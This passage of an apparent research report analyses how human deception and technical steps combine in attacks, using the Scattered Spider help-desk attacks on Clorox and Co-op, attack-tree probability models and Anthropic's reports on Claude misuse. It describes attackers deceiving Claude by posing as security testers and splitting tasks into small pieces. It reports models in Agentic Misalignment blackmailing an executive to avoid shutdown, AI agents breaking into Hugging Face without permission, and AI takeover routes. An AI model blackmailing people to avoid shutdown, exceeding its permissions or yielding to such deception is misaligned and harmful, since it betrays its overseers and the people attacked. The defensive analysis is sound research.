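Extortion can still be profitable when most victims refuse to pay. The median payment Coveware recorded in that quarter was $400,000. If a gang extorted 50 companies and a fifth of them paid that amount, it would collect $4 million. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, only 8% less than the year before, while the number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by about half.

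Because this last decision matters so much, defenders can still limit the harm after every earlier defence has failed. Working backups make a decryption key less valuable. They don't help against a threat to publish stolen data, but telling the people affected about the theft might. If Harrow had already told its customers that their contracts had been stolen, the attacker could still publish the prices, but could no longer charge Harrow for keeping the theft secret.

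## How human and technical steps combine in one attack

The invented attack on Harrow switched between technical and human steps four times, before and after both the call to the help desk and the message to the sales manager. Reports on the criminal group Scattered Spider describe real attacks that alternate in a similar way. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) describes the group as English-speaking and known for posing as employees or contractors to get past IT help desks. US prosecutors accuse its members of 120 network intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and allege that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*).

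### From a phone call to a privileged account at Clorox

The 2024 attack on Transport for London is the one most firmly linked to Scattered Spider. Two young men pleaded guilty to it in June 2026, and the NCA, the UK's agency against serious and organised crime, calls them leading members of the group. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Flowers and Jubair* (2026) does not list the steps they took, but it describes a mixture of social engineering and sophisticated software that gave them access "at increasingly high levels".

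Court documents give a much more detailed account of an August 2023 attack on Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, and included transcripts of the attacker's calls. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider* names the group as the attacker, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed this. The calls do closely match the method described in the FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with CISA and agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK, updated in July 2025.

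According to the agencies, the group researches employees on business websites, on social media and in leaked databases, and looks for people with elevated access. It then makes calls to find out what a help desk requires before it will reset a password. The group makes further calls, to the help desk and to employees, to collect those details about one person, and only then asks for the reset.

In Clorox's account, reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, somebody posing as an employee phoned the help desk on 11 August and asked for a new password for the login service Okta. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. The caller claimed not to have that password either, so the agent reset both. The caller then said that multi-factor authentication (MFA) wasn't working, and the agent reset that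 too. Later calls that day led to a second reset of each, and an agent also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. Clorox alleges that nobody ever checked the caller's identity.

The attacker logged in as this employee, gathered information about Clorox and picked out a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker obtained resets for that person's account, which had privileged access. Computer Weekly reports that the attacker used it to secure a lasting foothold and begin lateral movement. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion within three hours but still had to take systems offline and pause manufacturing. It puts the total damage at $380 million.

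Clorox has not described the attacker's research or confirmed whether ransomware was involved. The table fills those gaps with the group's usual practice, as the FBI and its partners describe it.

| Step | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research employees | Technical | Usual practice |
| Persuade the help desk to reset the first employee's login | Human | Clorox's complaint |
| Log in and gather information about the company | Technical | Clorox's complaint |
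| Persuade the help desk to reset the second employee's login | Human | Clorox's complaint |
| Log in with privileged access and begin lateral movement | Technical | Clorox's complaint |
| Copy data, and sometimes encrypt systems | Technical | Usual practice |
| Demand payment | Human | Usual practice |

The four steps in the complaint contain three switches between human and technical work. The research adds a fourth switch, and a ransom demand would add a fifth. Counting each help desk call as its own step would not add any, because the calls are all human work. But the attacker may have tried to log in between calls, which could explain why the same things were reset twice for the same employee. If so, the attack had more switches than Clorox describes.

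Each time the attacker switched between human and technical steps, they used what they had gained from one to carry out the other. A reset let them log in, and what they read after logging in showed them whose account to ask for next. Research can help a caller in the same way. When the help desk's verification tool was unavailable, Clorox's rules allowed staff to identify callers by their username and their manager's name, both of which an attacker might find without speaking to anyone.

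### One human step at Co-op

The number of switches varies a lot between attacks. In April 2025, attackers broke into the British retailer Co-op. Investigators have linked this and several other attacks on retailers to Scattered Spider. Rob Elsey, who runs Co-op's technology, told MPs that the attackers had impersonated a colleague and answered the security questions correctly, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). They began to misuse the account about an hour after it was reset.

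Co-op's systems flagged the account within minutes, and its staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts. The attackers still copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. Six days after the break-in, software they had left in the network tried to contact an outside website. Elsey said ransomware would normally arrive at that point. Co-op blocked the connection and rebuilt about 40 important machines. It paid no ransom and never communicated with the attackers.

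On this account, the Co-op attackers switched only twice, from research to impersonation and from impersonation to technical work. They never got as far as negotiating. Yet the single human step mattered as much to this break-in as the repeated calls did at Clorox, because every later step depended on it. The number of switches gives an idea of how closely human and technical work are interwoven, but not of how much an attack depends on people.

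The agencies' advisory also describes human steps that neither company reported. After getting in, Scattered Spider has used victims' internal messaging tools to contact employees and persuade them to help it gain higher privileges. Its members have frequently joined conference calls where a company's staff were discussing how to remove them, sometimes using invented employee identities backed by fake social media profiles.

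### Attack trees, with AND and OR

A list of steps describes the path an attacker took, but to find out whether a human step mattered, an analyst also needs to know the other paths the attacker could have taken. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a simple way to draw these paths. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it below, then keeps dividing each of those into smaller steps.

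Schneier's example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they sit under an OR node. To overhear the combination, the thief has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers during it, so these two steps sit under an AND node.

The analyst can then give each step at the bottom a value and work upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest alternative, while an AND node costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the safe's owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would be to hire thugs to make threats, which Schneier supposes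 would cost $60,000. The thief's costs would triple, but the attack would still target a person.

Clorox blames Cognizant's help desk for handing over the passwords. Cognizant replies that it provided a narrow help desk service and that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system", according to The Record. If the attacker had to get a login and then get past the defences inside the network to do so much damage, the two steps form an AND node in the attack tree, and stopping either would have been enough. Both companies could therefore be right that the other might have prevented the damage, but the tree does not show which of them had the duty to do so.

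Later researchers extended these diagrams in many ways. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) divides the models it covers into descendants of threat trees, which work back from a feared event, and models based on Bayesian networks. In a Bayesian network, the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it, so an analyst can include a fact about people that affects several steps at once, such as whether a help desk checks callers' identities. All the models in the survey are acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. They therefore can't show an attacker failing and trying again as a loop, and the analyst has to include repeated attempts in the probability of a single step or draw each attempt separately.

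MITRE's Attack Flow, the format for showing how the ATT&CK techniques in an attack connect, uses similar diagrams, but mostly to record incidents. Analysts draw each action as a box, with arrows to the actions it made possible, and can add AND and OR operators, conditions and the machines or accounts affected. A flow for Clorox would show that the calls about the second employee depended on information gathered through the first employee's account, which separate ATT&CK labels would not show. A record of an incident leaves out anything the attacker never needed to try.

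### Cut sets

A cut set, in the sense used here, is a set of steps that would close every path to the goal if defenders blocked all of them. (Engineers who study equipment failures often use the term for almost the opposite, a set of faults that together cause the failure.) Consider an attack with this tree:

- Gain an administrator's permissions (AND)
  - Enter the network (OR)
    - Phish an employee
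    - Exploit a software flaw
  - Escalate privileges

Escalation is a cut set by itself because the attacker can't reach the goal without it. Phishing and the exploit together form another cut set, but phishing alone doesn't because the attacker can still use the exploit. Hutchins and colleagues claim that one mitigation stops an intrusion, which amounts to saying that every stage is a cut set by itself. Checking for cut sets could also identify a step shared by several AI takeover routes.

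Cut sets also resolve an ambiguity in the claim that attackers "need" people. Suppose Harrow's attacker could get in only by deceiving the help desk or by bribing an administrator. Neither step would be necessary, because the attacker could use the other instead, but some human step would still be necessary.

### A worked example with probabilities

We can give the steps in this tree invented probabilities. Phishing works 40% of the time, the exploit 20% and escalation 50%. We assume that the steps are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, and that the attacker tries the second way in if the first fails.

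The probability that both ways in fail is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the attacker enters with probability 0.52. The probability of entering and then escalating is 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26. The table shows how different defences would change these figures.

| Defence | Chance of entry | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Make phishing impossible | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Make the exploit impossible | 0.40 | 0.20 |
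| Halve the chance of escalation | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Make escalation impossible | 0.52 | 0 |

Phishing was the most common way in. Removing it helps a great deal, but the attacker still succeeds one time in ten. Halving the chance of escalation helps nearly as much, because every attacker who gets in has to escalate.

The example also shows why incident statistics can mislead a company about what a defence would achieve. Imagine 100 attacks on similar companies by attackers who always try phishing first. Phishing gets them into 40 companies, and the exploit gets them into 12 of the other 60. An investigator would correctly report that 77% of the 52 break-ins began with phishing. If phishing became impossible, however, break-ins would fall by only 62%, from 52 to 20, because eight of the 40 phished companies also had a flaw that the attackers could have exploited.

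If the same attackers tried the exploit first, it would get them into 20 companies, and phishing would get them into 32 more. Investigators would then blame phishing for 62% of the break-ins, even though the companies and the attackers' abilities were the same.

### Trying again

Attackers can try again after a failure. The formula that gave the chance of at least one click among Harrow's 400 employees also applies to repeated attempts. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

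Suppose that training cuts the success rate of a single phishing attempt from 40% to 5%, and the attacker responds by making 20 attempts instead of one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 64%, and the attacker's chance of reaching the goal rises from 0.26 to about 0.36. The company is less safe than before, even though its staff are much harder to fool. Limiting the number of attempts would have helped more than the company might expect from the single-attempt figures.

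In the April 2025 attack on Marks & Spencer, the attackers got in through what the company's chairman, Archie Norman, called sophisticated impersonation, which also involved a third party. He told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that 50,000 people work on the company's systems and that an attacker "has only to be lucky once". Marks & Spencer noticed the attackers two days after they got in and did not hear from them directly for about a week.

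### When the steps are not independent

Calls to the same help desk are rarely independent attempts. If one help desk in 20 always gives in and the other 19 never do, a caller who picks one at random has a 5% chance of success. Calling that same desk 20 times still gives only a 5% chance, because its habits don't change between calls. The attacker would do better to call 20 different companies. Failed calls may also alert staff, making later calls less likely to work.

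Repeated calls can also succeed more often than they would if each call were independent. Scattered Spider's early calls collect information that its later calls need, so a call that ends without a reset may still have helped the caller. A defender who counts that call as a failed attack would underestimate the next call's chance of success.

The same problem affects steps that an attacker needs in succession. At Clorox, the attacker had to persuade the help desk to reset two employees' logins. Suppose each deception works 30% of the time across all companies. If the two were independent, both would work 9% of the time. But if 30% of help desks never check callers and the rest always do, both would work 30% of the time, because a help desk that failed once would fail again. A Bayesian network can represent this by making both deceptions depend on whether the help desk checks identities. The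 defender can also see from it that one change, checking every caller's identity, would block both.

Dependence between alternative ways in has the opposite effect. A company that is slow to fix software flaws may also be careless about phishing. In the extreme case, the exploit works only at companies where phishing would have worked too. The chance of entry in the worked example then falls from 0.52 to 0.40, because the exploit never helps an attacker whose phishing has failed. Making phishing impossible would only halve the chance of reaching the goal, from 0.20 to 0.10.

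Finally, the chance that a later step succeeds can depend on how the attacker completed an earlier one. For instance, an attacker doesn't need to escalate privileges if the help desk has already reset an administrator's password for them. An analyst assessing a real company would therefore want a separate estimate for each way in, rather than a single figure of 50% for escalation.

### Frequent, necessary and cheapest

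People who call employees the weakest link may mean that attackers often use a human step, that attackers can't succeed without one, or that a human step takes fewer resources than the alternatives. Each claim can be true when the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Incident counts such as Verizon's and Mandiant's can show that attacks often include a human step, but not what the attackers would have done if the deception had failed, because investigators see only the path that worked.

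To show that a particular attacker needs a human step against a particular target, an analyst has to rule out every path without one. The FBI and its partners report that Scattered Spider has sometimes bought employees' credentials or broken in through another company's service, so the group does not always need to deceive a help desk. But those paths may not have been open at Clorox. Perhaps no credentials were for sale, or those on sale lacked the second proof of identity.

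A company can test whether an attack needs a human step by hiring a red team and forbidding it to deceive, bribe or threaten anyone. If the team reaches the goal, no human step was necessary. If it fails, that is only weaker evidence that one is needed, because real attackers may have more time or know of a flaw that the team missed. Schneier warns that whoever draws an attack tree may have forgotten an attack. Elsey explained that Co-op pays outsiders to act as a criminal gang, first without a company device and then with one. The second test shows how far attackers could get after entry, however they got in.

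Whether an attack needs a human step occasionally depends on how its goal is defined. In campaigns like CL0P's, the victim's decision to pay is necessary if the goal is extortion, but not if the goal is only to steal the data.

Showing that a human step is the cheapest option also requires prices and success rates for the alternatives. If an attacker can keep making independent attempts at the same price, the average cost of one success is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose calling a help desk for an account reset takes $20 worth of the attacker's time and works 5% of the time. Each reset costs $400 on average, less than the $700 or so that Verizon reports for an ordinary stolen account. If better checks reduce the success rate to 2%, the average rises to $1,000. A sensible attacker would then buy an account instead, so the checks may not prevent a break-in.

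The best option also depends on the attacker. Members of an English-speaking group can pass for employees of a British or American company more easily than people who speak little English, who might do better to buy an exploit. Attackers also differ in how they weigh the risk of prison. The two Transport for London attackers each received five and a half years, and a cautious criminal would take the risk of such a sentence into account.

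When a gang that runs extortion as a business uses one method most often, it is reasonable to infer that the method is the easiest or cheapest for them. The inference is weaker for people who enjoy the work. In the Transport for London case, the judge concluded that the two men had acted mainly out of "selfish bravado", and one of them had broadcast the intrusion to a small audience, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales. Someone performing for an audience may choose a method because it is impressive, even when an easier or cheaper one is available.

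## What AI systems do at each stage of real attacks

AI can change which route into a company is easiest. If a model can write malicious software in an hour but can't hold a convincing phone conversation, attackers who use it have a reason to prefer technical steps. If it can do both, they can pick whichever the target defends less well. The most direct evidence of how attackers use AI comes from the companies that run the models, because they can see what attackers ask for.

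### What banned accounts asked Claude to do

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its AI model, Claude, for malicious cyber activity. They chose accounts they knew enough about to identify the techniques involved. They summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques in it, and matched these to the version of ATT&CK then in use. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in that version.

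| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most accounts used Claude to build tools and make them harder to detect. Far fewer used it for work inside a network. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7% of the observations. Data collection looks like an exception, but an account could probably be counted there for writing a program that copies files, even if nobody ran it.

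The pattern changed slightly over the year. Between the first and second six months, capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%. Attackers may have been deceiving just as many people despite the fall in phishing, because they may have already had the templates they needed, used another model, or phoned their targets instead. Spearphishing was about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest-risk ones, so a request for help with it was weak evidence of how dangerous an account was.

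Guru and colleagues measured that danger by giving each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the actor seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They chose not to multiply the components because an account with working malware but no known victim would then have scored zero. The score ranks accounts by how much they should worry defenders, but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

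The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues point to the growing number of actors who asked for help inside networks, but accept that better detection may have contributed. The share may also have risen because fewer low-risk accounts left enough detail to analyse.

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. Part of this difference probably comes from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement and similar activities a high weight.

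### What requests to one company's model can't show

Suppose Harrow's attacker had used Claude to write the exploit for the unpatched server, but had phoned the help desk personally. Anthropic would have seen the attacker develop the exploit, but not the social engineering that let the attacker in.

Requests also don't show whether an attack worked or even took place, since someone who asks for malware may never use it. The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of attackers, because they leave out everyone Anthropic didn't catch, everyone who used another company's model or one running on their own computer, and everyone who used no AI.

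Only 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement, but that figure is a poor guide to how often attackers move through networks or how good AI is at it. Coveware found lateral movement in 76% of its extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026. Its clients come to it after an attacker has got far enough to demand money, whereas many of the people behind the banned accounts may never have entered a network. Others may have moved through one with ordinary remote access tools, without needing Claude's help.

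### Which stages evaluations have tested

AI developers can avoid some of these problems by testing directly what a model can do at each stage. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) described an early effort at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and Google's records of other incidents, to select seven typical attack chains. One was phishing, and the other six were malware, denial of service (overwhelming a website with traffic), intercepting communications, attacks on previously unknown flaws, and two ways of attacking websites.

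Rodriguez and colleagues reasoned that AI would matter most where it made an expensive stage of an attack cheap. To find the expensive stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, and converted their answers into monetary costs. They called a stage a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
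|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 of 13 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3% |

The stages come from the Lockheed Martin kill chain, which has no stage for deception, so the cost of deceiving someone would mostly fall under delivery or exploitation. On these figures, an AI system that made deception free would save an attacker much less than one that made malware free. But cost shares don't measure how much more often a better lie succeeds. The attacks were also chosen for their severity, whereas an ordinary thief who phones a help desk may spend almost nothing on weaponization.

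Rodriguez and colleagues then gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 challenges that another company had written and kept private. The model had 30 turns at each and solved 11 of them:

- both of the basic checks that it could follow instructions
- 4 of 8 easy challenges
- 4 of 28 medium ones
- 1 of 12 hard ones

The model Rodriguez and colleagues tested did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting software flaws, with about 6%. They concluded that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Their conclusion covered only one early model, and attackers were using AI to exploit flaws in real networks before the end of the same year.

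None of the types of challenge they describe involved manipulating a person. The model had to find and exploit flaws, evade security tools, or attack simulated networks. Even the techniques listed under delivery, the stage at which a phishing email would arrive, were technical, such as intercepting traffic. They identify three bottlenecks in phishing: learning about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and sending it. They don't include getting the recipient to believe the message. They expect AI to write more convincing phishing emails but didn't test this.

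Newer evaluations often divide the work in the same way. ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using in 2026, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The trials of AI-written phishing emails and AI phone calls measure whether people click or talk, but not what an attacker could do next. The simulation described by ThaiCERT came closer to a whole attack because the same AI assistant both hid security alerts and wrote to the next victim.

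A more informative test would give a model a network with a flawed server and a simulated help desk, and let it choose which to target. Testers could fix the flaw and see whether the model targeted the help desk instead. If it did, and succeeded, a low score on software challenges alone would have understated the danger.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

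The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. Their software divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and used the results to set the next tasks.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Little | Chose the targets and got Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general directions |
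| Exploitation | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept records of the whole attack | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

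Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

These approvals are not human steps in the sense used for the Harrow attack, because nobody deceived or pressured the operators. A person on the attacker's side can slow an attack down, but a company can't train that person to refuse. It matters to the target whether anyone on its own side had to cooperate, and there is no sign that anyone did. According to MITRE, the group got in through a flaw in an internet-facing system and then used credentials found inside. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the attack, none of which is phishing, user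 execution or social engineering. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the record might be missing an email or phone call that didn't involve Claude.

The attackers had to deceive Claude, which Anthropic had trained to refuse harmful work. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. They also kept each task small enough to look harmless. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model. Under this report's definitions, the deception was a technical step because Claude is not a person. It still closely resembles the call to Harrow's help desk, in which the caller used a false identity to ask for something a real employee might need.

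The defence is similar too. A careful help desk checks who is calling before it resets a password, and Anthropic now sends some of the riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make through a programme that verifies security professionals (Guru and colleagues list this among the changes that followed their study).

Claude's mistakes also limited the campaign. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That assessment applies to the models of 2025, and the obstacle matters less for tasks where trying a result shows whether it is wrong, such as logging in with a password.

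### Whether ATT&CK has a label for orchestration

GTG-1002 was unusual in using AI to choose and connect the steps of an attack, which Anthropic calls orchestration. The steps themselves were ordinary. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics in the group's activity. The median account in their study used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100.

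ATT&CK had no label for orchestration because orchestration isn't a tactic or a technique and serves every purpose at once. The closest label in MITRE's record of the campaign is for obtaining access to AI, which would also apply to an attacker who asked Claude to translate a single email. Attack Flow wouldn't fill the gap by itself either, because it can show that one action led to another but not whether a person or a model chose the next step.

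Guru and colleagues suggest adding categories that cut across the existing ones, for behaviour such as an AI system selecting its own targets. Anthropic has been discussing such changes with MITRE.

The current version, v20, doesn't seem to include them. MITRE says v20 adds techniques in which attackers target or use AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a copy of the matrix for students, marks the new entries, which include direct and indirect prompt injection (giving an AI system instructions that make it act for the attacker). It shows no new entry for orchestration under the tactics from reconnaissance to defence impairment.

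MITRE files prompt injection under execution and the social engineering of people under stealth. If Harrow replaced its help desk with an AI agent and an attacker talked the agent into resetting a password, an analyst might file the incident under execution instead of stealth, even though the conversation could be almost identical. A count of social engineering would then fall although attackers had not changed their method.

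### Phishing and extortion in later cases

Other attackers soon adopted the same approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The security company Trend Micro found two separate campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America in which AI agents worked from initial access through to exfiltration. Anthropic's cases show what attackers can do with AI, but the company picked its most notable ones, so they don't show how attackers usually use it.

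GTG-20006, one of the groups Anthropic describes, relied heavily on deceiving people. Anthropic says its findings fit public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, one of the three Russian groups whose attacks Hönö reconstructed. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every point in its operations. It mainly gained access through a form of phishing that abuses the legitimate sign-in process for cloud email.

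AI did much of the work that supported the deception. It built lists of people to target, set up the websites and servers, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. The operators mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

An automated phishing email still manipulates people rather than being a purely technical step, because it fails if nobody believes it. But automation weakens a defence that worked for Lockheed Martin in 2009, when analysts recognised the third malicious email by the backdoor it shared with the first two. An attacker who can rebuild the backdoor as easily as rewrite the email's story leaves fewer shared traces for analysts to find.

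AI can also write the messages that follow the first one. In the 2018 attacks that Ho and colleagues studied, some attackers wrote back to reassure recipients who had doubts. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) mentions Kali365, a tool whose AI reads emails and writes tailored replies to help with business email compromise. It also mentions forged tax certificates that the attacker behind the Mexican breach had Claude produce from collected data. It gives no figures on how many people were fooled in either case.

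Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters used AI in almost the opposite order. One of them automatically searched 1.8 million phone apps for credentials that developers had left in the code. Most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for that person began with those credentials or others taken from a code-sharing site. Another affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The step aimed at people came last, when the criminals threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid.

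AI can help with threats too. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* covers attackers who use AI to look for embarrassing or sensitive information about people, which they might then use for extortion or coercion. Finding something to blackmail Harrow's payroll clerk with would once have taken an attacker time, but an AI system could run the same search on all 400 employees.

### AI systems acting without a malicious operator

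In each of these cases, a criminal or a spy decided to attack, but AI systems have also taken such steps when nobody asked them to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained administrator-level access, moved between connected systems and copied private code, apparently without deceiving anyone.

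Simulations had already shown models manipulating people as a step in an attack. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managing email for an invented company learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

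The model didn't need initial access, because the company had already given it an account. Reading the emails was a technical step, while threatening the executive was a human step and a clear case of coercion. Neither would have been enough alone, because the emails supplied the secret and the threat used it to put pressure on the executive. An evaluation that tested hacking and persuasion separately could easily have missed the combination, which required little skill at either.

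Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced and was bound to find out about the affair. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail somebody in an ordinary job. In one variation, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that a test can underestimate the problem if the model recognises it as a test, although a model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable.

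In a later study, *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Gomez ran a similar scenario with ten models and found an average blackmail rate of about 39%. The rate fell to about 1% when the models could raise their concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows what the models of late 2026 would do in the same position.

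The executive in these simulations was fictional, but the software maintainer whom an AI agent pressured during AISI's test in summer 2026 was a real person.

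## Whether persuasion, cyber and weapons are separate routes to AI takeover

In AISI's test, an AI agent put pressure on a software maintainer in order to plant malicious code, combining persuasion and cyberattack in one operation. An AI system attempting a takeover could do the same, and might add weapons. Researchers and AI companies tend to assess these dangers separately. That makes sense for designing tests or choosing experts, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how likely a takeover is or where people could stop one.

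### Who divides the dangers this way

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine dangerous capabilities that AI developers should test for:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning, which means carrying out plans with many dependent steps
- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes a model knowing whether someone is testing it
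- self-proliferation, which means escaping the developer's systems and continuing to run elsewhere

Three of the abilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed correspond to the persuasion, cyberattack and weapons routes. But they expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several abilities, and called for research into which combinations would be most dangerous. A model might not need every ability itself, because users, hired workers or other AI systems could supply the missing ones.

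AI companies use similar categories to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google looks for dangerous levels of ability in three areas where a person could misuse a model to do harm: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google assesses misaligned AI separately, by asking whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. That assessment doesn't depend on whether the model would use persuasion, hacking or weapons.

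OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, covers the same three areas and adds loss of control. The company's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three categories and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

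Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits the three-way division least well. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for AI that can automate research, but none specifically for cyberattacks or persuasion.

The website TakeOverBench comes closest to dividing AI takeover into separate routes. Two organisations that work on extinction risk, the Existential Risk Observatory and Pause AI, launched it in January 2026. It matches public benchmarks to the nine capabilities, then links the capabilities to four takeover scenarios. In these scenarios, AI takes over by using weapons of mass destruction, manipulating people, improving itself, or colluding with other AI systems in powerful positions.

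TakeOverBench lists cyber-offence as a requirement of both the weapons scenario and the persuasion scenario, though cyberattack is not the main means of takeover in any of the four scenarios. It also lists situational awareness, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation for both. At least four of the six requirements for takeover by persuasion are therefore among the seven for takeover by weapons.

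| Source | Persuasion | Cyber | Weapons | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | One of nine capabilities | One of nine capabilities | One of nine capabilities | Separate tests of how a model behaves |
| Google | An area of misuse | An area of misuse | An area of misuse | A separate threshold |
| OpenAI, governance framework | A risk category, with no tiers yet | A risk category with three tiers | A risk category with three tiers | A fourth category, loss of control |
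| Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold | Two thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons | A threshold for high-stakes settings |
| TakeOverBench | A takeover scenario | A requirement of two scenarios | A takeover scenario | The subject of the whole site |

None of these sources divides takeover into exactly persuasion, cyberattack and weapons. The companies mostly use these labels for ways people could misuse AI, and it would be unfair to criticise them for a theory of takeover they haven't proposed. The categories still matter for takeover because they influence which abilities companies measure, and anyone estimating takeover risk has to rely on those measurements.

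### Persuasion campaigns that break into accounts

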